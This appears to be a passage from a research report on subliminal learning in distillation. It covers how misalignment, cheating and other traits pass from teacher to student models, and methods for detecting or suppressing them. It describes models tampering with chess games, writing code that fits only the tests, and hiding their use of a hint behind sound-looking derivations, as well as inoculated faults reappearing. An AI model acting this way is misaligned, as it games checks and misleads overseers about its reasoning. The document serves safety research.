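Nief and colleagues trained students on number lists using LoRA adapters of different ranks. The teacher's animal preference transferred most strongly at a middle rank (8 for cats and 64 for eagles), and weakly or not at all at very low and very high ranks. It did not transfer with full fine-tuning. They suggest that at some ranks, the student can match the teacher's numbers only by also picking up the animal preference. With more trainable parameters, it could presumably fit the numbers without changing anything else.

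Blank and colleagues also found that traits passed to students only under low-rank training. They don't conclude that the effect is an accident, because the student's vector is a natural consequence of imitating a teacher whose activity is shifted by a vector. Either way, a developer's choice of training method can determine whether the trait passes on. The theorem also applies to full fine-tuning, where no effect appeared, which confirms that a guarantee about one tiny training step can have very little bearing on a finished model.

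It's unclear how far this criticism applies to the original results, because Cloud and colleagues ran their main experiments through OpenAI's fine-tuning service, and OpenAI doesn't publish the details of its method. Askin and colleagues' experiments with open models also used LoRA, so they don't show that misalignment would pass to a fully fine-tuned student.

Nief and colleagues also varied the system prompt. Their students trained on number lists from a wolf-loving teacher, with a prompt that identified the model as Qwen, one that identified it as ChatGPT, or no prompt text. The table shows how often responses at rank 32 mentioned wolves. The untrained model mentioned them in 8.9% of responses.

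| Prompt in training | Tested as Qwen | Tested without a prompt | Tested as ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 50.4 | 12.9 | 19.9 |
| None | 2.3 | 16.0 | 18.8 |
| ChatGPT | 0.7 | 13.0 | 95.7 |

The preference was strong only when the test used the same named prompt as training. Students trained with other prompts all scored about 13% and 19% in the last two columns, so those rates probably reflect the test prompt more than the wolf-loving teacher. Switching off the LoRA changes only at the word "Qwen" removed most of the effect.

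This makes subliminal learning an unreliable way for a trait to spread. Developers often test a model with the same standard system prompt that users later get, in which case the trait would show both in testing and in use. But if the prompts differ, a test could miss a trait that users encounter.

The signal within the data is also fragile. Shuffling the numbers in each response destroys it, according to *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026). Gisler and colleagues mention other work in which transfer weakened when the student's prompts were worded differently from the teacher's.

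Results vary between model families even when teacher and student share a base. Nief and colleagues found the effect in Qwen2.5 and Gemma 3 but not in Llama 3.1. Zhao and Zhong found related traits rising together in Llama 3.1, but they measured small changes in probability rather than the model's answers. Askin and colleagues transferred misalignment to the same Llama model, but their teachers had learned harmful behavior through fine-tuning, which may leave a stronger signal than a one-line prompt about animals.

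The effect usually doesn't occur between different base models. Number lists from GPT-4.1 nano influenced another copy of GPT-4.1 nano but not Qwen2.5. Gisler and colleagues cite one study that found transfer between base models through ordinary written answers, but those answers contained associations with the trait that the filter had missed. Learning from such associations would be a more familiar kind of learning, as in Azarbal and colleagues' experiment with honest code.

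### From animal preferences to harmful conduct

Most demonstrations concern a model's favourite animal, which is harmless and easy to measure. There is much less evidence about conduct. For mathematics traces, it comes mainly from the original experiment and the comparison by Askin and colleagues, both of which used teachers that researchers had deliberately misaligned. A developer's ordinary teacher would presumably differ much less from its base model. The reasoning behind the theorem implies that a smaller difference should affect the student less, but neither experiment tested mildly misaligned teachers.

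In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) extended the number experiment to cheating at chess, using an opponent that the model can beat only by tampering with the game. They altered the internal activity of Qwen3.6-27B so that it tried to cheat in nearly every game, then trained three students on its number lists. These students tried to cheat in 58.3% of games, compared with 10.9% for the original model. Students trained on numbers from an unaltered teacher, or from teachers altered in random directions, tried to cheat in at most 7.3% of games, so training on numbers doesn't cause cheating by itself.

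Each student played only 64 games per test, but all three cheated in at least half of them. These students had matched the teacher's probabilities, which contain much more information than the written numbers.

That difference was large in another experiment. A teacher answered in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, and otherwise in English. Students trained to match its probabilities on number lists partly learned the rule, answering in French 23.5% of the time after a woman's name and never otherwise. A student trained only on the written numbers reached 17.0% at best, and needed 50 times as many lists. Most datasets of reasoning traces contain only text, so the chess result may overstate the risk for developers who use them.

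The researchers say their results prove that such transfer is possible, but they don't claim to know how much it matters in practice. They also tested a skill, letter counting, and again found that it didn't transfer between different base models. A student built on the same base model as the teacher improved from 27.3% to 59.8% after training on answers to unrelated requests. A student built on a different base model scored 9.5%, about the same as its control, although it could learn to count letters when trained on the task directly.

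### What an answer filter leaves in

Filtering out traces with wrong answers removes a trait only to the extent that the trait leads to wrong answers, and a misaligned teacher can still be good at mathematics.

Reading the traces may not help much either. Suppose a model is equally likely to write "so" or "thus" at one point in each trace, and a trait raises the share of "so" to 52%. A single trace reveals almost nothing about the trait, since both words are correct and common. In 10,000 traces, "so" would appear about 5,200 times instead of 5,000, a difference of four standard deviations. Training adds up the loss over all 10,000 traces, so it can respond to a pattern that no single trace shows. These numbers are invented, and a real trait would probably shift many tokens slightly.

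Choosing which text to train on can itself affect what a model learns. In a preliminary note, *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, Long and Paulo (2026) report changing a model's favourite animal by training it on truly random numbers, with no teacher, and leaving selected numbers out of the loss. They selected those numbers with the animal in mind. An answer filter isn't designed to promote a trait, so there's little reason to expect it to favour a particular one.

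Whether the teacher and student share a base model is a better guide to the risk than the quality of the traces. Cloud told Brodsky that developers need to worry in only a limited number of settings, because the effect occurs when both models derive from the same base. The effect is therefore unlikely in a Qwen student trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces and more likely in self-training. In Zelikman and colleagues' training loop, teacher and student share a base in every round, much as they do in Vo and colleagues' chains. If a model picked up a bad disposition in one round, the answer filter could not detect it in the next. It is uncertain whether the disposition would persist, because Vo and colleagues' chains used number lists and a preference for owls.

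None of these experiments compared right-answer with wrong-answer traces. The gradient argument doesn't depend on whether an answer is right, which suggests that a misaligned teacher's wrong-answer traces should be able to carry its trait about as well as its right-answer traces. To test this, researchers could split one misaligned teacher's traces by whether the final answer is right, then train a student from the same base on each set. They would also need to train matching students on an aligned teacher's traces, because wrong answers might affect conduct for other reasons. They should ask the test questions both with and without a request for reasoning, since Egan and colleagues' students showed little of what they had learned when asked directly.

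## How can a developer find out what else was transferred?

A developer can look for unwanted traits in the teacher and its traces, limit what the student learns during training, and test the student afterwards. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from small experiments with traits that researchers planted.

### Testing and choosing the teacher

It makes sense to test the teacher first, because one round of tests covers every trace it will write. A developer would ask it open-ended questions about advice, honesty and rule-breaking, both with an ordinary prompt and with the exact prompt that will generate the traces. That second prompt can bring out behavior the teacher otherwise rarely shows.

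Such tests can easily miss behavior that depends on a narrow context. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 4.3% of its answers were misaligned when a question about making quick money mentioned the maritime industry, and 8.7% were misaligned when a question about boredom on a road trip was changed to ask about a fishing trip. A tester who didn't know about the recipes would have had little reason to ask about fishing.

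Testing the teacher also can't reveal behavior that first appears in the student, such as s1.1 justifying harmful requests in its reasoning and then answering them.

Developers should also record which model wrote each trace, with what system prompt, and which filters the trace passed. These records can't detect faults by themselves, but if a teacher later turns out to be faulty, developers can use them to find which traces to remove. They can also check whether someone deleted a prompt between generation and training, and whether the teacher and student share a base model. Company names may not make a shared base model obvious. For instance, DeepSeek has released reasoning models built on Alibaba's Qwen.

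Choosing a teacher with a different base should block most subliminal learning, but the student can still learn habits that are visible in the text. The change may even make visible faults more harmful. Dubiński and colleagues also trained GPT-4.1 on deliberately wrong trivia answers. When the test repeated the training instruction, 11.6% of its answers to unrelated questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 had written the training answers itself, and 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. With DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-32B as students, misalignment rose as the training text became less predictable to the student. The training answers were short and deliberately wrong, so it's uncertain whether the same holds for long traces with unintended errors.

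### Screening the traces

Reading the traces, or having a model read them, catches some indirect signs of transfer. Egan and colleagues told a teacher model to love lions and had it continue lists of human names. "Lionel" made up 7.9% of the names it produced and "Leo" 6.0%. A GPT-4.1 judge detected the pattern, and filtering cut the set from 24,857 lists to 5,590, but students trained on the remaining lists still acquired the teacher's preference. For the mathematics traces, the researchers also discarded every wrong answer, and that didn't stop the transfer either.

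Persona vectors offer a way to screen text without relying on its visible meaning. To find one for flattery, say, researchers have a model answer questions in a flattering way and in a neutral way, then take the average difference in its internal activity. They can then calculate how far a training set would push a student in that direction:

ΔP = (1/n) Σᵢ [a(xᵢ, yᵢ) − a(xᵢ, yᵢ′)] · v / ‖v‖

Here v is the persona vector, xᵢ is a problem, yᵢ is the teacher's trace and yᵢ′ is the student's own answer before training. The function a gives the model's average activity at one layer while it processes the answer. A positive result means the teacher's text lies further along the trait's direction than the student's own answer.

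*Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) reports that these directions form early in pretraining and still steer the finished model. A developer could therefore find them once in a base model and reuse them in later versions.

A vector that identifies a trait well may still poorly predict the effects of training. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues prepared eight vectors for undesirable traits, and each perfectly separated new examples of its trait. They then used a variant of this measure to compare their two sets of false news answers. The instructed lies had usually caused more misalignment than the other set, but only the sycophancy vector separated the two sets on all seven events tested, by 0.24 to 0.56 standard deviations. The researchers don't consider this difference a clean sign of misalignment, and they wouldn't expect it in text written another way.

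The method also covers only the traits that someone thought to include. *From Data to Behavior* (2026) sets out the more general task of predicting, from a dataset and a base model, whether training will cause unintended behaviour. It reports that neither people nor leading models could identify the relevant signals by reading the data. But it makes predictions only for a whole dataset and leaves identifying individual bad examples to later work, so a developer who got a warning still wouldn't know which traces to remove.

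### Searching for a trait that nobody has named

Egan and colleagues designed STIFLE to find a hidden trait without a list of candidates. They assume that a teacher's trait affects all its data in much the same way, while the skills in the data vary from task to task. The method has three steps:

1. The teacher writes datasets for several unrelated tasks, such as continuing lists of colours, solving word problems and summarising news.
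2. The developer fine-tunes a separate copy of the base model on each dataset and records the change in its parameters, Δⱼ.
3. A program looks for the direction that appears most consistently in those changes.

The estimate of the trait's direction is

û = S⁻¹Δ̄ / ‖S⁻¹Δ̄‖

where Δ̄ is the average change and S is the covariance matrix, which measures how the changes differ between datasets.

In an invented example with four datasets, the changes along the trait's direction are 0.9, 1.1, 0.9 and 1.1, and those along a skill's direction are 2, 2, 6 and 6. The average change is 1 for the trait and 4 for the skill, so the average points mostly towards the skill. Dividing each average by its variance (0.01 for the trait and 4 for the skill) gives 100 for the trait and 1 for the skill, so the resulting estimate points almost entirely towards the trait.

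The researchers tested STIFLE on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with nine animal preferences and ten tasks. For each task, they estimated the direction from the other nine tasks and removed it from the student. At some strength of removal, the preference disappeared with almost no loss of performance on the task. To identify the trait, they increased the edit to five to eight times the amount needed to cancel that part of the change. The student then mentioned the animal even when asked unrelated questions, such as what the capital of France is. Even larger edits made it incoherent.

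These results are encouraging, but the problem was an easy version because every teacher got its preference from the same system prompt in all ten tasks, which fits the method's central assumption very well. STIFLE returns a direction even if the teacher has no hidden trait, and Egan and colleagues don't report how often it would raise a false alarm. The exaggerated edit also reverses the student's original change instead of enlarging it. Reversing a preference for owls still produced talk of owls, but a reversed tendency to cheat might be much harder to recognise.

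Egan and colleagues argue that a trait which transfers unevenly between tasks is less worrying, because the student won't show it reliably. The fish recipes give reason to doubt this, since a model can be safe almost everywhere and still misbehave in one setting. STIFLE could also miss a disposition that is part of a skill. If assuming that every problem has an answer helps with mathematics and also weakens refusals, the habit would vary with the amount of mathematics in each dataset, and STIFLE would treat it as a skill.

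### Explaining the behaviour away

A developer who already knows of a fault in the traces can use inoculation prompting, which means requesting the fault in the training prompts only. This can reduce how much of the fault the student learns. Wichers and colleagues developed the method at the same time as Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), and both papers are called *Inoculation Prompting*.

Training changes a model most where the model gave the text a low probability. Suppose a student gives the first token of a hacked solution a probability of 0.01 with an ordinary prompt and 0.6 when the prompt asks for a hack. The token adds 4.6 to the loss in the first case and 0.5 in the second. Tan and colleagues suggest that training with the second prompt therefore puts less pressure on the student to become a model that hacks in general.

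In one experiment, they trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on mathematics answers written in Spanish, all in capital letters. When the training prompts asked for Spanish, the model later wrote English in capitals in 35% or 75% of its answers, depending on the test prompt, though it had seen no such text in training. When the training prompts asked for capitals, it later wrote ordinary Spanish almost every time.

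The instruction has to describe the fault. Tan and colleagues found that telling the model it was malicious and evil nearly eliminated the emergent misalignment caused by three datasets, while an irrelevant instruction of similar form had no effect with the insecure code dataset. Small differences in wording can matter too. Wichers and colleagues found that "Behave as if the above solution is correct" reduced flattery much more than the same sentence beginning with "Respond". They recommend choosing instructions that bring out the fault in the model before training. In four settings, the correlation between how strongly an instruction did this and how well it later protected against the fault ranged from 0.57 to 0.90.

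*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) proposes a variant of inoculation that also includes clean examples without the request. It reports that this variant led to less unwanted behaviour on ordinary prompts than plain inoculation in all 36 comparisons. Africa and Holmes (2026), in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*, tested the variant on several faults. The table shows their results for Qwen3.6-27B. "Asked" means the test prompt contained the training request or a close variation of it.

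| Fault | Untrained, asked | Ordinary training, not asked | Inoculated, not asked | Inoculated, asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code that fits only the tests (%) | 31.5 | 96.3 | 4.9 | 75.6 |
| Agreeing with a wrong answer (%) | 51 | 29.8 | 17.7 | 50.3 |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 59 | 24.7 | 18.2 | 25.4 |

Inoculation worked extremely well against the coding fault as long as nobody asked the student to cheat. But the student had still learned the fault, and when asked to cheat, it complied more than twice as often as the untrained model. Inoculation helped modestly with flattery and harassment, and in another model, OLMo-3.1-32B-Instruct, it raised the harassment score from 8.8 to 20.3.

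A prompt can bring a fault back without explicitly asking for it. Dubiński and colleagues inoculated GPT-4.1 against insecure code with the instruction about being malicious and evil. It then gave misaligned answers even when a system prompt told it to be direct and honest. The same prompt had no such effect on a model without that training. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4.1 on a few answers that matched Hitler's biography. Without inoculation, it called itself Hitler 31% of the time when questions had the same format as those examples. With inoculation, seven of ten models did so at most 1% of the time, but repeating the training instruction raised the rate to nearly 100%. The opposite instruction, never to adopt an unexpected character, also raised it substantially.

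Africa and Holmes tried to prevent this by replacing the English request with a newly invented token, which they removed before anyone could use the model. After Qwen was trained on reckless sports advice with ordinary inoculation, typing the English request made 32% of its answers misaligned, compared with 0.1% when the new token was used in training. The method failed against flattery and harassment, and OLMo also lost part of a trait the researchers wanted to keep. An attacker with access to the weights could recover some of the bad advice from two of the three models, so the behaviour was hidden from ordinary users but still in the model. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026), which builds a special token into an earlier stage of training, also found that every related cue it tested brought some misalignment back.

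Results in reinforcement learning vary widely. In *Countdown-Code*, two models cheated in nearly every training attempt but almost never after the researchers removed the added instruction. In *The Persona Hierarchy Model* (2026), inoculated models still cheated 23% to 45% of the time, depending on the test prompt, with large differences between runs. Africa and Holmes report that Anthropic has nonetheless used inoculation in training Claude Opus 4.6 and as a backup measure for Claude Mythos Preview.

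Recontextualisation changes the prompt between generation and training. The model answers under a prompt that discourages misbehaviour, then trains on those answers under a prompt that permits it. It therefore trains on examples of good conduct even where the prompt allows worse. Azarbal, Gillioz and Turner's honest-code experiment instead used the more permissive prompt to generate the answers. Tan and colleagues cite recontextualisation as an effective remedy for models that exploit flaws in their instructions during reinforcement learning.

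For ordinary traces with wrong answers, the equivalent of inoculation might be stating in the prompt that the attempt may contain mistakes. None of these experiments tested that.

### Gradient fingerprints

A developer can also look for traces whose effect on the model's parameters resembles that of known cheating. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, calculate how training on a response y to a prompt x would change a small set of added parameters, φ:

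F(x, y) = normalise(M ∇L(y | x; φ))

L is the usual training loss, and M is a fixed random matrix that compresses the result into a fingerprint. A program sorts the fingerprints into two clusters, and a strong model labels 16 examples from each to decide which cluster contains the cheating.

In their mathematics test, the researchers put the right answer in the prompt, disguised as a problem number. In one example, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct wrote a plausible derivation that ended in the hinted answer, 6, but didn't mention the hint. Without the hint, it answered 5. The researchers counted a right answer as cheating if the model answered wrongly when they replaced the hint with a false one.

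Fingerprints detected cheating with an F1 score of around 80%, both on programming and on logic questions from a law school admission test. A high F1 score means that a method finds most of the cheating and raises few false alarms. A language model that read the same responses scored about 10% on programming and 40% on the logic questions. TRACE, a method that cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer, scored about 60% on both.

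Wang, Pham and colleagues also used each method to choose training data. They collected a partly trained model's responses with right answers and fine-tuned the model on those that passed the filter. The table shows the percentage of problems the model then solved properly, except for the logic test, where it shows ordinary accuracy.

| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic |
|---|---|---|---|
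| Partly trained model | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Right answers, chosen at random | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Right answers, chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Right answers, chosen by fingerprint | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
| Reinforcement learning without the flaw | 48.4 | 36.5 | – |

In programming, the first two filters left the model worse than before, although every response had passed the answer check. Fingerprints worked better but recovered only a small part of the performance lost to cheating.

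The comparison favours fingerprints somewhat, since the other methods got no labelled examples. Detection became less accurate once more than 90% of the responses involved cheating, because the clustering tends to form groups of similar size. It would presumably have the same trouble when cheating is rare, as it would be for a developer whose traces are mostly good. The experiments also tested responses from the model being trained, so they don't show how well fingerprints would work on another model's traces.

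### Testing the finished student

Accuracy tests reveal little about conduct, so the developer has to measure conduct directly, using the kinds of questions and control students that the previous two sections described.

The tests also need to be large. If a student misbehaves in 1% of its answers, 100 answers will contain no example 37% of the time (0.99¹⁰⁰). With 300 answers, that falls to 5%.

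A model's internal activity can help a developer choose which questions to ask it. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) found that a prompt was more likely to bring back a suppressed fault if the activity it produced was similar to that produced by the training instruction. Similarity of activity predicted this better than similarity of wording. A developer who knows the training instruction could therefore search a large pool of harmless prompts for the ones most likely to reveal a problem.

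Another option is to give the original model and the student the same text and compare their activity. For a set of n prompts, the average change along a persona vector is

(1/n) Σᵢ [a_student(xᵢ) − a_original(xᵢ)] · v / ‖v‖

Comparing the student's activity along a trait vector before and after fine-tuning can reveal a trait that its answers don't show, as with the owl preference in Vo and colleagues' tenth-generation students. Fine-tuning changes a model's activity for many harmless reasons, so a shift along the vector is a reason to run more behavioural tests. The absence of a shift doesn't show that the student is safe, because the vector may be for the wrong trait.

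The student's traces don't reliably show how it reached its answers. Students can reach right answers through invalid steps, and the model with the disguised hint wrote a derivation that looked sound and gave no sign of the cheating. An openly stated plan to cheat is strong evidence of a problem, but a clean trace is much weaker evidence of good conduct, because the student learned to write that kind of text whether or not its answer depends on it.

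On some tasks, a program can check the work in place of a human reader. It can replay a maze search, recalculate each step of an arithmetic problem, or run code on tests that the model has never seen. A developer can also replace a hint with a false one to test what the answer depends on. Most prose arguments and open-ended advice can't be checked this way, and even a fully valid solution is little evidence of how the student will behave elsewhere.

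### What a stricter filter could cost

Suppose 1,000 of 100,000 traces contain an unwanted habit. A detector that finds 80% of them and wrongly flags 10% of the others would remove 800 bad traces and 9,900 good ones, leaving 200 bad ones in the data. The numbers are invented, but any imperfect detector has this problem when the fault is rare.

A detector would probably wrongly flag long attempts with guesses, dead ends and changes of approach more often than short, tidy solutions, because the long attempts contain more steps that can look like mistakes. A strict filter could therefore remove many of the traces that students learn to search from, and shift the data towards easier problems.

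Some studies have measured both the benefits and the drawbacks of a safeguard. Egan and colleagues tracked task performance while removing a preference, and Wang, Pham and colleagues measured how many problems a model solved properly after filtering out suspected cheating. But nobody appears to have measured how a filter for unwanted dispositions affects both a student's broader behavior and its ability to explore hard problems. Researchers could filter one set of long traces at several levels of strictness, train a student on each version, and compare each student with one trained on the same number of randomly chosen traces. They would also need to match the difficulty of the problems.
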